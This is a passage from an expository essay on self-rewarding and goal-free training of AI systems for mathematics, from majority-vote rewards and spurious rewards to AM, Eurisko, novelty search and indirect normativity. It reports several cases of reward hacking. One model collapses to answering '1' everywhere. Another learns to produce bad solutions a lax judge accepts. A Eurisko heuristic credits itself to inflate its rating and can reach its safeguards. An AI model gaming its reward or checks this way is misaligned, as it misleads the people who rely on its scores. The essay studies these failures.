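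This behavior earned the full reward, because if a model answers "1" to every question, all its attempts agree. It is also hard to train away, because once all the attempts get the same reward, none has a positive or negative advantage. In Schaul's terms, the feedback was no longer aligned with the observer's standard.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy began to fall on a small held-out set of problems with known answers, for which 1% of DAPO was enough. Using fixed votes from the original model also kept training stable and gave similar results. Training only on the easiest third of the problems helped too, even when the researchers chose that third by how strongly the model's own answers agreed.

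The last two methods don't require any true answers during training. They work by staying close to what the original model knew, which was quite a lot. But without true answers, the researchers couldn't have known the model was getting worse, because its rewards were rising. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacked a formal account of when majority votes can be trusted.

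Other researchers have rewarded confidence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) defines a model's confidence at each point in its answer by looking at the k words it considers most likely:

C = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ) / k.

The confidence score is high when one word is far more likely than the others. With k = 2 and natural logarithms, probabilities of 98% and 1% give a confidence of about 2.31, while 50% and 50% give 0.69. A model that assigns 98% probability to "4" after "2 + 2 =" gets the same score as one that assigns 98% to "5", if the second most likely word has the same probability in both models.

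Wu and colleagues cite several studies that rewarded models for confidence or self-agreement and reported large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but these methods did not produce similar gains in Llama or in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Chen and colleagues found that making a model more certain was not enough to make it more accurate. Confidence is useful only if the model is already more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

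### Why a system can sometimes judge itself

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In the number puzzle Countdown, you might have to make 19 from some of the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 can take a while, but anyone can check it in a few seconds. Similarly, finding that the integral of x cos x is x sin x + cos x takes some skill, but checking it only requires differentiating the answer, which gives sin x + x cos x − sin x = x cos x. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap.

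In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used the gap to let a model grade its own work. A small Qwen model attempted Countdown puzzles, and a frozen copy of it judged whether each solution was correct. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With the three less explicit sets, the model being trained eventually learned to produce bad solutions that the judge accepted, and its true performance suffered. With the most explicit set, it did about as well as a model trained with an exact checker, and both improved by roughly 20%.

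Simonds and colleagues then had the Qwen model practise on integrals, including problems it had generated itself. It reached 43% on problems from the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a competition for university students. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 42%. The Qwen model's scores then levelled off. The researchers thought this was probably because the judge had not improved along with the model.

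A judge doesn't have to be better at solving the problems than the system it judges. In another experiment, GPT-4o judged a model that already scored 50% on the same exam, and that model reached 67%. This makes sense if a system can be better at judging solutions than at producing them, just as a food critic who can't cook very well can still help a good chef improve.

The gap between the skill needed to produce mathematical work and the skill needed to judge it varies with the task. In an ordinary-language proof, the writer may say that a step is "clearly" true, and working out whether it is can take as much skill as writing the proof. Lean can check a proof mechanically, but somebody has to translate the proof into Lean first. There may be no gap when judging whether a problem is interesting, since recognizing a good problem seems to take much the same judgement as thinking of one.

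### Rewards from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported results that seem to contradict the idea that improvement needs a standard. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but changed what earned a reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems, rose in every case:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
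| Matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, and so unrelated to the mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewards based on the true answers. With Llama and OLMo models, coin-toss rewards generally left scores flat or lowered them.

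Shao and colleagues looked for something distinctive about Qwen and noticed that it often reasons by writing computer code, even when it can't run the code. Before training, it did so in about 65% of its answers to MATH-500, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with the various false rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers.

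The increase in code use can't explain the whole gain. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, going from 65% code to 90% would have raised the overall score of about 49% by only about 8 points, not 21. Even always writing code would have added only about 12 points. Something else must have improved too, perhaps the code itself.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues proposed an explanation of how rewarding answers by coin toss could strengthen a habit. GRPO limits how far one update can raise a word's probability, in proportion to its current probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes writing code, a habit that happens to work well. Chen and colleagues dispute this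 explanation because they found that the limit makes the model more certain but gives it no useful information about which answers are right.

### The dispute over leaked test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test, so they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after Qwen's training, Qwen completed none of the questions. Its training data had almost certainly included many of the MATH-500 questions and their answers.

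They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, rewarding answers by coin toss made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that false rewards had only helped Qwen recall answers it had already memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorization and tries to trace how such rewards activate it inside the model.

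Part of the gain may not have come from learning. Wu and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when the questions came in a standard chat format. Without that format, its score was already close to what it later reached through training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that to support a claimed gain in reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the original model when the original is shown a few worked examples, which requires no training.

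Leaked questions do not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues also found such gains in Llama and in QwQ, another model family. Mao and colleagues found them on newly generated arithmetic problems, using two versions of OLMo saved during its original training, one just before the training moved to more specialized material and one shortly afterwards. They trained both versions on the same attempted solutions with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. When the later version had produced the solutions, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9.

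When the earlier version had produced the solutions, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. This variation fits fairly well with the unstable training that Wu and colleagues observed. Anyone who wanted the 80% model would still need a standard, in the form of an answer key, to find out which of the 16 runs had produced it.

Mao and colleagues replaced the practice questions with random text. The best run still raised a model's score from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run got above 23% once they removed that too. The model couldn't have learned any mathematics from random text and coin tosses. The training seems to have sometimes made it more likely to use skills it had already learned.

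Random rewards therefore show that a system can improve by a standard that nobody applied during the reward training. The models started with a large advantage, because they had already learned from text by people who mostly cared whether their mathematics was right. But random rewards would not correct a model whose strongest habits were bad, which may be why so many models didn't benefit.

### Why improvement levels off

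Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, develops a general mathematical theory of systems that produce attempts, score them and update themselves. He shows that such a system will improve on average if its scores agree well enough with the true standard and the attempts and scores don't contain too much random error. Self-correction typically fails when the part that scores answers is as error-prone as the part that produces them. When training stalls, he recommends improving the part that scores.

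Chojecki also argues that no system can expect to improve without a judge that distinguishes between attempts. The average gains from coin tosses seem to conflict with this, but his theory treats each update as a small step in the direction that the scores indicate, and with random scores those directions cancel out on average. The effects of random rewards presumably come from complications in real training algorithms, such as GRPO's limit.

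Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, make the stronger claim that a self-improving program such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps whichever new version scores higher, can only get as good as the test that scores it. In their experiments with a fixed test, progress stalled once all the candidates looked about equally good.

This is right if "good as the test" refers to the differences that a test can detect, since a judge that finds every answer equally good can't help the system improve. But a system can become better than its judge at the task itself. The model that GPT-4o judged was already better than GPT-4o at integrals and still improved.

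One solution is to improve the judge as well. In 2026, Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops judges alongside the systems they score. Each judge stays fixed for a while so that scores remain comparable. At certain checkpoints, the program tests new judges and the current one on a set of examples with known answers, and replaces the current judge only if a new one is very likely to be more accurate. It then discards the old judge's scores, which would otherwise keep influencing which systems survive.

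The gains in mathematics were small. The best system from this method averaged 4.33 on written proofs, on a scale of 0 to 7, compared with 3.73 for one developed with a fixed judge and 4.07 for one designed by hand. The hand-designed system produced more perfect proofs, earning full marks on 55.0% of problems compared with 48.3% for the best system from this method. The method also needed about four times as much computation as the one with a fixed judge. Gains were much larger for writing research papers, but other AI systems judged the quality of those papers.

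Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the known answers also limit their method, because a new judge is tested only on the qualities that those examples measure. If the examples include marked proofs but no ratings of how enlightening the proofs are, a judge gains no advantage from recognizing enlightening ones. People have to supply such ratings or find another way to reward that quality.

### Rewards and the goals of the trained system

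In all these experiments, people chose the problems and the rule for giving rewards, even when the rule was a vote or a coin toss. Training didn't require the model to have the rule as a goal, just as the student who hates mathematics didn't have to care about her answer key. After training, the model can keep solving problems without rewards.

A model might still acquire a goal that matches its reward, such as giving correct answers. Random rewards show that it doesn't have to, since some models trained on them got better at mathematics even though no goal about mathematics matches rewards given at random. The model that ended up giving nearly the same answer to every question is harder to interpret. It behaved as though it wanted its answers to agree, but the rewards may only have strengthened a habit. Test scores can't settle this, because a model that cared about the truth could give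 exactly the same answers as one that cared about nothing.

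## How a system can choose mathematical problems without a given goal

In the training methods described so far, people chose the problems. A system that chose its own would need some rule for preferring one problem to another. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat chose mathematics to test his ideas about representing knowledge in a program, because he wanted a science whose work had no specific goal.

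### AM and its ratings

Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion. Each concept had about 25 slots for information including its definition, examples and worth, and most of the slots were blank. AM also had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which proposed tasks, filled in slots and created new concepts. It was given no knowledge of numbers or proofs. It had no list of theorems to find and no condition for winning, losing or finishing. Its only aim was to work on tasks with high interest ratings.

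Ratings ran from 0 to 1,000. To rate a task, AM combined the ratings R₁, R₂, … of the reasons for doing it with the worth of the type of action (A), the slot (F) and the concept (C):

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1,000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C).

The first factor could not exceed 1. Suppose the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, for four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 648, which is divided by 1,000 to give a first factor of 0.648. If checking is worth 100, examples 700 and primes 800, the second factor is 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 700 + 0.5 × 800 = 630, and the priority is 0.648 × 630 ≈ 408. AM always ran the task with the highest priority and gave it one second of computing time for every ten points of priority, here about 41 seconds.

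Lenat meant this formula as a first guess, but he never needed to change it, and his experiments suggested that its exact form hardly mattered. The system's judgement depended mostly on the reasons and their ratings, and he had written a small formula for each of those by hand.

One of AM's heuristics was to consider loosening any test that very few things passed, as long as some did. When AM tried 244 random pairs of lists, only two pairs were equal, so it added the task of generalizing equality to its agenda, with a reason rated at 3 × 242/2 = 363. Loosening equality gave it the relation "has the same size as", from which it built the natural numbers. Another heuristic was to look at whatever makes an operation give an extreme result. AM applied this to the operation of listing a number's divisors and picked out the numbers with none, one, two or three divisors. Those with exactly two are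 the primes. AM later conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and it also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture.

This is impressive for a program that nobody had told to look for numbers. AM found no new mathematics on its own, but it led its author to numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12, which has more divisors than any smaller number. He hadn't met the idea before, although Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers sixty years earlier.

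The ratings could also have led AM to create an endless series of pointless concepts, for example by narrowing the primes to the odd primes, then to the odd primes ending in 7, then to those that also contain a 4. To prevent this, Lenat manually gave the slot for examples a higher worth than the slot for special cases. Otherwise, AM might have kept narrowing a concept long after it had no examples left.

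Simon Colton's program HR, which he developed from the late 1990s and named after G. H. Hardy and Ramanujan, also rated concepts by a weighted mixture of measures, including simplicity and novelty. It came up with refactorable numbers, which are numbers divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors and is divisible by 3. Every odd refactorable number is a perfect square, because only squares have an odd number of divisors. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. This is quite good evidence that HR's measures matched human taste in this case, but a person had chosen the measures and could change their weights.

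### Why AM slowed down

AM performed worse as it moved away from the concepts it had started with. Lenat at first blamed its heuristics. A good heuristic mostly summarizes past experience, and AM had no experience with the concepts it had just invented. For example, it never mastered remainders, which held up its progress in number theory. It also gave exponentiation, which mathematicians use constantly, a low rating and dropped it because it found no obvious properties of it.

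Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could invent and revise its own heuristics. While working on it, he arrived at a different explanation, which he gives in *EURISKO*. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and made new concepts by altering these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Because Lisp is so closely tied to mathematics, small changes to a short definition often give another useful mathematical concept. But once AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of change rarely produced anything worthwhile. Seen this way, he wrote, it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

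In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also asked where the meaning of a concept discovered by a program resides. If a large share of AM's candidate concepts were good because of how people had designed Lisp, AM's ratings deserve less credit than they seemed to, since good concepts are much easier to pick out when many of the candidates are good.

Other researchers doubted whether anyone knew why AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found its techniques somewhat obscure and used it as an example of AI research that produces impressive programs without making their theoretical content clear. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success but also a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain what it did well and badly. Haase (1987) observed that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed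 to promise never appeared. So AM shows that a program can reach some central ideas of arithmetic without aiming at them, but it's weak evidence that its particular ratings were the reason.

Eurisko started its mathematical work with about 200 concepts. In around 500 hours, it considered a thousand more and rated 200 of them interesting. People who looked at those 200 agreed. It found several useful heuristics, but none that was both powerful and specific to number theory or set theory.

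One of Eurisko's heuristics quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got the highest ratings without contributing any mathematics. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

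Similar tricks succeeded in a war game called Traveller, where fleets designed by Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, mostly by exploiting loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, and the first hit left 100. Eurisko's author wanted it to find such loopholes, because the tournament's rules decided the winner. In mathematics, the only score was Eurisko's own, so exploiting a loophole in it was no use to anyone.

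Lenat also guided Eurisko's work on the fleets. Each morning he went through its results, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid, and rewarded those he liked. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the first tournament win.

### Problems at the edge of ability

Some newer systems replace AM's hundreds of hand-written ratings with a single measure of how hard a problem is for the system itself. As shown earlier, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt or on none, so the useful problems are those it solves on only some attempts.

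In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model both set tasks and solve them. The tasks were about short computer programs, such as working out what a program returns for a given input, so a computer could check the answers by running the program. If the solver succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1.

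With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875 and one that it gets right four times earns 0.5.

A coding version of Qwen2.5 trained this way improved from an average of 23.9% to 39.1% on several mathematics tests, though it received no practice problems and set itself only coding tasks. A Llama model gained much less. Qwen2.5 models can also improve on such tests when their rewards are random, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the choice of tasks.

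Minimo, the agent in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, applies the same idea to theorems. It begins with only the axioms of a subject, invents conjectures and tries to prove them. When it finds a proof, it rates the conjecture as harder if its network had assigned that proof a lower probability. It then trains to produce conjectures that are hard but that it can still prove.

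*STP* (2025), by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, describes the Self-play Theorem Prover, which works in Lean. The system trains its conjecturing part on statements that its prover can prove only occasionally. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection translated from problems written by people, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method. Besides difficulty, the system used existing theorems to build its conjectures and favoured those that resembled LeanWorkbook statements it hadn't yet proved, so people indirectly set its direction.

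Difficulty alone doesn't determine which kinds of problems a system should choose. Suppose a model can usually multiply three-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but gets four-digit products right only one time in eight. By this rule, four-digit products are excellent problems. Once the model has mastered them, it can move on to five digits, then six, and it would never need to try any other kind of problem.

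The rule can even favour problems from which there is nothing to learn. For example, a puzzle's answer might be a digit from 1 to 8, scrambled so thoroughly that the solver can only guess at random. In eight attempts, the solver has about a 66% chance of being right at least once, and the average reward for setting the puzzle is 0.53. A problem that the solver can work out half the time earns an average of 0.50. A proposer that maximised only this reward would therefore do slightly better by setting such puzzles.

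### Compression and the simplest unsolved problem

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, has a rule that excludes such puzzles. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposed that something is interesting to a learner to the extent that the learner is getting better at compressing it:

interest = bits needed to store the data before learning − bits needed afterwards.

Suppose you have a list of fifty numbers that begins 1, 4, 9, 16, and storing it takes 500 bits. You then notice that they are the first fifty squares, which you can record in 60 bits. The list's interest at that moment is the 440 bits you saved, and it falls to zero afterward because you have no more progress to make. The scrambled puzzles are never interesting in this sense, since no amount of learning makes their answers shorter to store.

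This rule comes closer than difficulty does to what mathematicians seem to like, which is finding that many facts follow from one idea. But the "glad" numbers, which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 17 and have a 4 among their digits, would also satisfy it. The list begins 54, 224, 241, 343, and anyone who works out their definition can store the list in far less space. After a few lists like this, a learner would recognize the pattern and need only the new remainder, divisor and digit, so its progress would shrink. But one could keep inventing arbitrary rules forever, each of a slightly different kind.

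If the learner also has to compress the rest of mathematics, squares have an advantage over glad numbers, because they turn up in geometry, algebra and number theory, and knowing about them saves space each time. This advantage depends on somebody giving the learner that larger body of mathematics. A learner that generates its own data could fill its memory with lists of glad numbers and keep making progress.

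Schmidhuber's *PowerPlay* (2011) is a method for inventing tasks one at a time. The program searches for a pair made up of a new task and a change to its own problem solver. It accepts the first pair it finds where

1. the old solver can't do the new task,
2. the changed solver can, and
3. the changed solver can still do every task accepted so far.

The search tries simple pairs first, roughly in order of how much computation they take to find and check. In effect, the program keeps looking for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve. Each new version does at least as well as the previous one on every task accepted so far, and better on at least one, so the program never has to decide whether gaining one skill is worth losing another.

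But the simplest unsolved problem is often not worth solving. A solver that doesn't know what 212 × 347 is can store the answer, then do the same for 212 × 348. Learning a general method of multiplication would cover all these cases at once, but each separate answer may be easier to find. Schmidhuber partly deals with this by letting the program count doing its old tasks faster or with less memory as a new task, so replacing a long table of products with one method would qualify. The program could still go on to build a table of answers to another kind of problem.

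### Novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went furthest in doing without a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved programs that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual approach is to keep the programs whose robots end up nearest the exit. They instead kept those whose robots ended up somewhere new, and measured newness by the average distance to the k most similar earlier results:

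novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.

In a hard maze where the passages leading most directly towards the exit were dead ends, only 3 of 40 runs that rewarded closeness to the exit produced a robot that reached it. When novelty was rewarded instead, 39 of 40 runs did, although the rule didn't refer to the exit. Once robots had been down every dead end, they had to try the long way round to get anywhere new.

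This result suggests that aiming for a goal can sometimes make it harder to reach, but it depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened up the outside of the maze so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search hardly ever found the exit, because there were always new places to go and almost none of them helped the robots reach it.

If theorems count as different whenever their symbols differ, a program can produce new but trivial ones forever by adding larger and larger numbers. Comparing the ideas in their proofs would make all these sums nearly the same, but somebody has to work out how to measure the distance between two ideas. In the maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley compared where the robots ended up, which is a natural measure if the goal is for them to get somewhere.

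Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the building game Minecraft, considers both novelty and difficulty when choosing its next task. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, explain that it keeps track of what it can do, weighs exploration against how learnable a task is, and measures progress by things like how many different items it has made. It did better than agents following an expert-designed curriculum. An agent that knows its own abilities can therefore judge what to practise next better than a person who doesn't know them. But Minecraft has a limited number of items, most of which its designers made useful for something, whereas the next concept in mathematics is not guaranteed to be useful.

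### Borrowing human judgement

If none of these rules can distinguish squares from glad numbers, a system could learn from people which problems are worth attention. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, first favoured tasks on which an agent was making progress, but found that the agent could be distracted by endless variations on what it already knew, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. They added a large language model as a second filter to pick out tasks that would be interesting, given what the agent could already do. In one test, they padded a simple survival game with many repetitive tasks and over a thousand impossible ones. The agent learned more of the worthwhile tasks with the language model filter than with the progress measure alone.

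The language model had never played the game, but it could predict what people would find dull. It had been trained on a huge amount of human writing, and people rarely write about collecting a fourth piece of wood.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, a language model writes small programs that score mathematical concepts, and an evolutionary search keeps and revises the programs that lead to rediscovering concepts mathematicians had already developed. In elementary number theory and finite fields, the search produced better measures than the hand-written ones it started from. These measures better describe mathematicians' existing taste, but it's an open question whether a measure chosen this way would recognize an important concept that nobody had thought of.

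A system that optimizes for a learned judge's score can also learn to imitate the surface features of good problems. Goldbach's conjecture is short, concerns primes and is easy to check for small numbers. A system could imitate it by asking whether every multiple of 14 above some limit is the sum of two primes whose last digits differ, then replacing 14 with 22, and then with 26. A judge trained on the style of famous conjectures might score all three highly, but a mathematician would probably lose interest after the second.

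All these systems lack a goal in the sense that nobody tells them which theorem to prove, but each has a rule for choosing, and people wrote the rule or supplied the examples behind it. Liu and van der Schaar consider a similar worry about agents that plan their own learning, which is that the planning may not really be the agent's own if a human programmed it to plan. They answer that all agents start with human programming, and that what matters is who makes the decisions as learning goes on. By that test, Minimo and Voyager choose their own problems, and so did AM, except for whatever influence its user had by interrupting. The test does not assess whether the choices are any good.

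### Who chose the problems in 2026

The most successful AI mathematics of 2026 used none of these rules, as far as published accounts show. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The immediate purpose was to measure the model. OpenAI said it had expanded these evaluations because the model had outgrown the company's existing mathematics tests.

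Many of the questions were much older than the evaluation, and mathematicians had decided that they were worth asking, often long before the model existed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions claimed solutions to the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science, and to the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s. An advisory group of mathematicians said that the release included solutions to hundreds of open questions, though it did not endorse the solutions.

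Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff also chose among the answers, picking the results that seemed especially important to them and grouping these into families of related work. There are 372 families, which is about 9% of 4,000, but this can't be treated as the model's success rate because the model may have solved many problems that the staff thought too minor to publish. Eurisko's creator made a similar selection each morning, but OpenAI's staff selected only among the model's proofs, not among its methods of choosing.

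The model may have had some freedom within each problem. A family can include the main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, and deciding which consequences to draw is a small version of choosing a problem. It's hard to tell how much of this the model did unprompted. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but the company did not publish the prompts. A prompt could contain just the question or also suggest a promising approach. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model to replicate the results.

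People had also picked out the Jacobian conjecture long before July 2026, when there were reports of a counterexample. It concerns rules made of polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another, such as the rule that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Another polynomial rule, which turns (x, y) into (x − y², y), undoes this one. The conjecture states that a polynomial rule can always be undone in this way if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the rule, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Ott-Heinrich Keller raised the question in 1939, and Stephen Smale put it on his list of problems for the twenty-first century, so whoever decided to work on it in 2026 did not have to work out that it was worthwhile.

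In a March 2026 conversation with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, Terence Tao described generating problems as one stage of mathematical work, along with generating strategies, choosing between them, carrying one out, verifying the result and communicating it (OpenAI, *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). Mathematicians have traditionally needed to be fairly good at every stage. Tao thinks that AI and formal verification now allow people to specialize, with AI filling some of the gaps. But if nobody can check the strategies that AI produces, the result is just hundreds of possibilities.

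The same applies to problems. One speaker said that an AI might produce a hundred conjectures, but that only a human expert could give an informed opinion of them.

Tao doesn't think every problem has to be a good one. Erdős posed about a thousand, and Tao thinks he knew that some were weak, but wanted to stimulate discussion and expected other mathematicians to pursue the important ones. By March, AI tools had solved perhaps 20 or 30 of them with fairly little human supervision, mainly ones that almost nobody had worked on. Tao expects more mathematicians to publish long lists of open questions. If somebody posts a hundred, AI might solve ten and a high-school student another five.

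This would make choosing problems easier, because a mathematician who can get answers to a hundred questions doesn't need to be sure that any particular one is important. But people would still write the lists. OpenAI seems to work similarly. Chen said it relies on the research community to work out which problems are important, and the company has also asked a physicist which important questions in the field looked suitable for AI.

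The conversation also included a story about a model that, when given one of Erdős's problems, would look it up online, see that it was still open, and conclude that it was too hard to try. The model did better when people told it not to use the internet and assured it that the problem was easy. A model that chose problems freely might choose them partly by their reputation, which it would also have learned from people.

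One idea from the discussion was to train a model only on what people knew up to a certain date, then judge its creativity against what they discovered afterwards. This could also help test how well a system chooses problems. The model would pick its own questions, and one could count how many of them mathematicians later found fruitful. Lenat had complained that one can often judge a new concept only in hindsight, but in this experiment the later discoveries would already be known. The test would give no credit for good questions that mathematicians never asked.

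## What an agent with a vague goal can do

Suppose a charity tells an AI system to use mathematics to do some good in the world. The system could list problems using a rule based on difficulty or novelty, but neither the rule nor the instruction would show which problems the charity ought to care about. What the system can sensibly do next depends on why the instruction is vague.

The charity's founders may have a precise goal that the system doesn't know. If the system knows only that they want to prevent either malaria or floods, it can ask them which, or look at how they have spent their money. Such evidence may not always be enough to identify a goal. The 2013 LessWrong discussion of Bensinger's essay included an AI that wants to build a shell around the Sun to collect its energy, and another that wants to do so only if there is a Sun. The two behave identically near a Sun, but somewhere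 without one, the first would try to make a Sun and the second wouldn't. An agent that had always lived near a Sun couldn't tell from its past behaviour which goal it had.

Alternatively, the founders may never have decided whether a malaria vaccine matters more than a flood barrier. Their goal then includes no ranking of the two, so asking them won't reveal one.

A goal can also be contradictory. The founders might want every village to receive more than the average grant, which is impossible.

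Finally, a goal can be exact but require too much computation to work out. The founders might leave their money to a hospital if White can always win at chess with perfect play, and otherwise to a school. The chess question has a definite answer, but nobody can work it out.

### Contradictory goals

If there are ten villages and £100,000 to give away, the average grant is £10,000. The system could give nine villages £11,000 each and the last one £1,000. This puts as many villages as possible above the average, but the founders would probably hate it. Giving credit for partial success makes a contradictory goal usable, but the result that scores highest may be nothing like what anyone wanted.

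Sometimes nobody knows that a goal is impossible. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other assumptions. No such proof exists, but their attempts produced many results about what would follow if the postulate were false, which helped lead to non-Euclidean geometry in the nineteenth century. They could make progress towards an impossible goal because they could judge each step of an argument by whether it followed from the previous ones.

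A contradiction does more damage to a system that relies on proofs about its own goal. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If the axioms of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine implied that an outcome was worth both 1 and 0, the machine could prove that 1 = 0, and therefore that any rewrite of its own code was better than keeping the current code. It could then accept a rewrite that destroyed it, whereas a machine that values every outcome equally never rewrites itself. Schmidhuber's guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes consistent axioms.

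### Goals that are too costly to compute

Another member of the forum asked Bensinger to consider an AI that has an encrypted goal and will follow it once it has decrypted it. Until then, the AI's behaviour can't depend on what the goal is. The commenter thought the goal might still predict the AI's long-term effects better than any other detail of its design, but accepted that it would probably never matter if decrypting it would probably take more resources than the universe contains.

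Bensinger replied that a goal encrypted this well shouldn't count as a preference. Any lump of matter could be an encrypted preference in that sense, since one can imagine an AI that would read a goal in it. He gave the example of an AI that has a copy of *The Wind in the Willows* where similar AIs have a module containing their preferences. He saw no reason to call the book that AI's goal.

Much depends on the length of the key. Suppose the AI can only try keys one at a time. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so an AI that tests a million a second will finish within 13 days. With a 128-bit key, an AI that tests a trillion a second might need about 10¹⁹ years, or nearly a billion times the age of the universe. The hidden goal is therefore a good guide to what the AI with the short key will do next month, but Bensinger is right for all practical purposes about the AI with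 the long key.

Provided their makers told them to decrypt the text and obey it, both AIs have a clear task before they know the goal. They can improve at code-breaking and at the number theory behind it. Kruel doubted that a system could judge its own improvement without a specific goal, but the instruction to find the key is specific enough for that, even if the encrypted goal is completely unknown.

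The commenter also pointed out that a goal can be hard to use without being encrypted. If working out what it implies in a particular case takes a lot of computation, the system never knows the answer exactly and has to act on its beliefs. In the chess example, most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw. A logical inductor would assign a probability to the claim that White can force a win, and the system could use that probability when deciding whether to start planning for the school.

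Some researchers have proposed deliberately giving AI systems goals of this kind. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the approach, which Bostrom named, as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, such as by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to turn the idea into an exact goal. Roughly, he defined a utility function as whatever a simulated person would write down after thinking for a very long time with enormous computing power. An AI with this goal couldn't run the whole simulation, but it could reason about the result. For instance, it could be fairly sure that the person would prefer a world with people in it to an empty one.

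One could give a mathematical system a similar goal, such as proving the theorems that mathematicians would value most after another thousand years of thought. The system couldn't produce the full list, but it could confidently exclude sums like 17 + 0 = 17 and 18 + 0 = 18, and rate Goldbach's conjecture as much more likely to be on it.

Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, his was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

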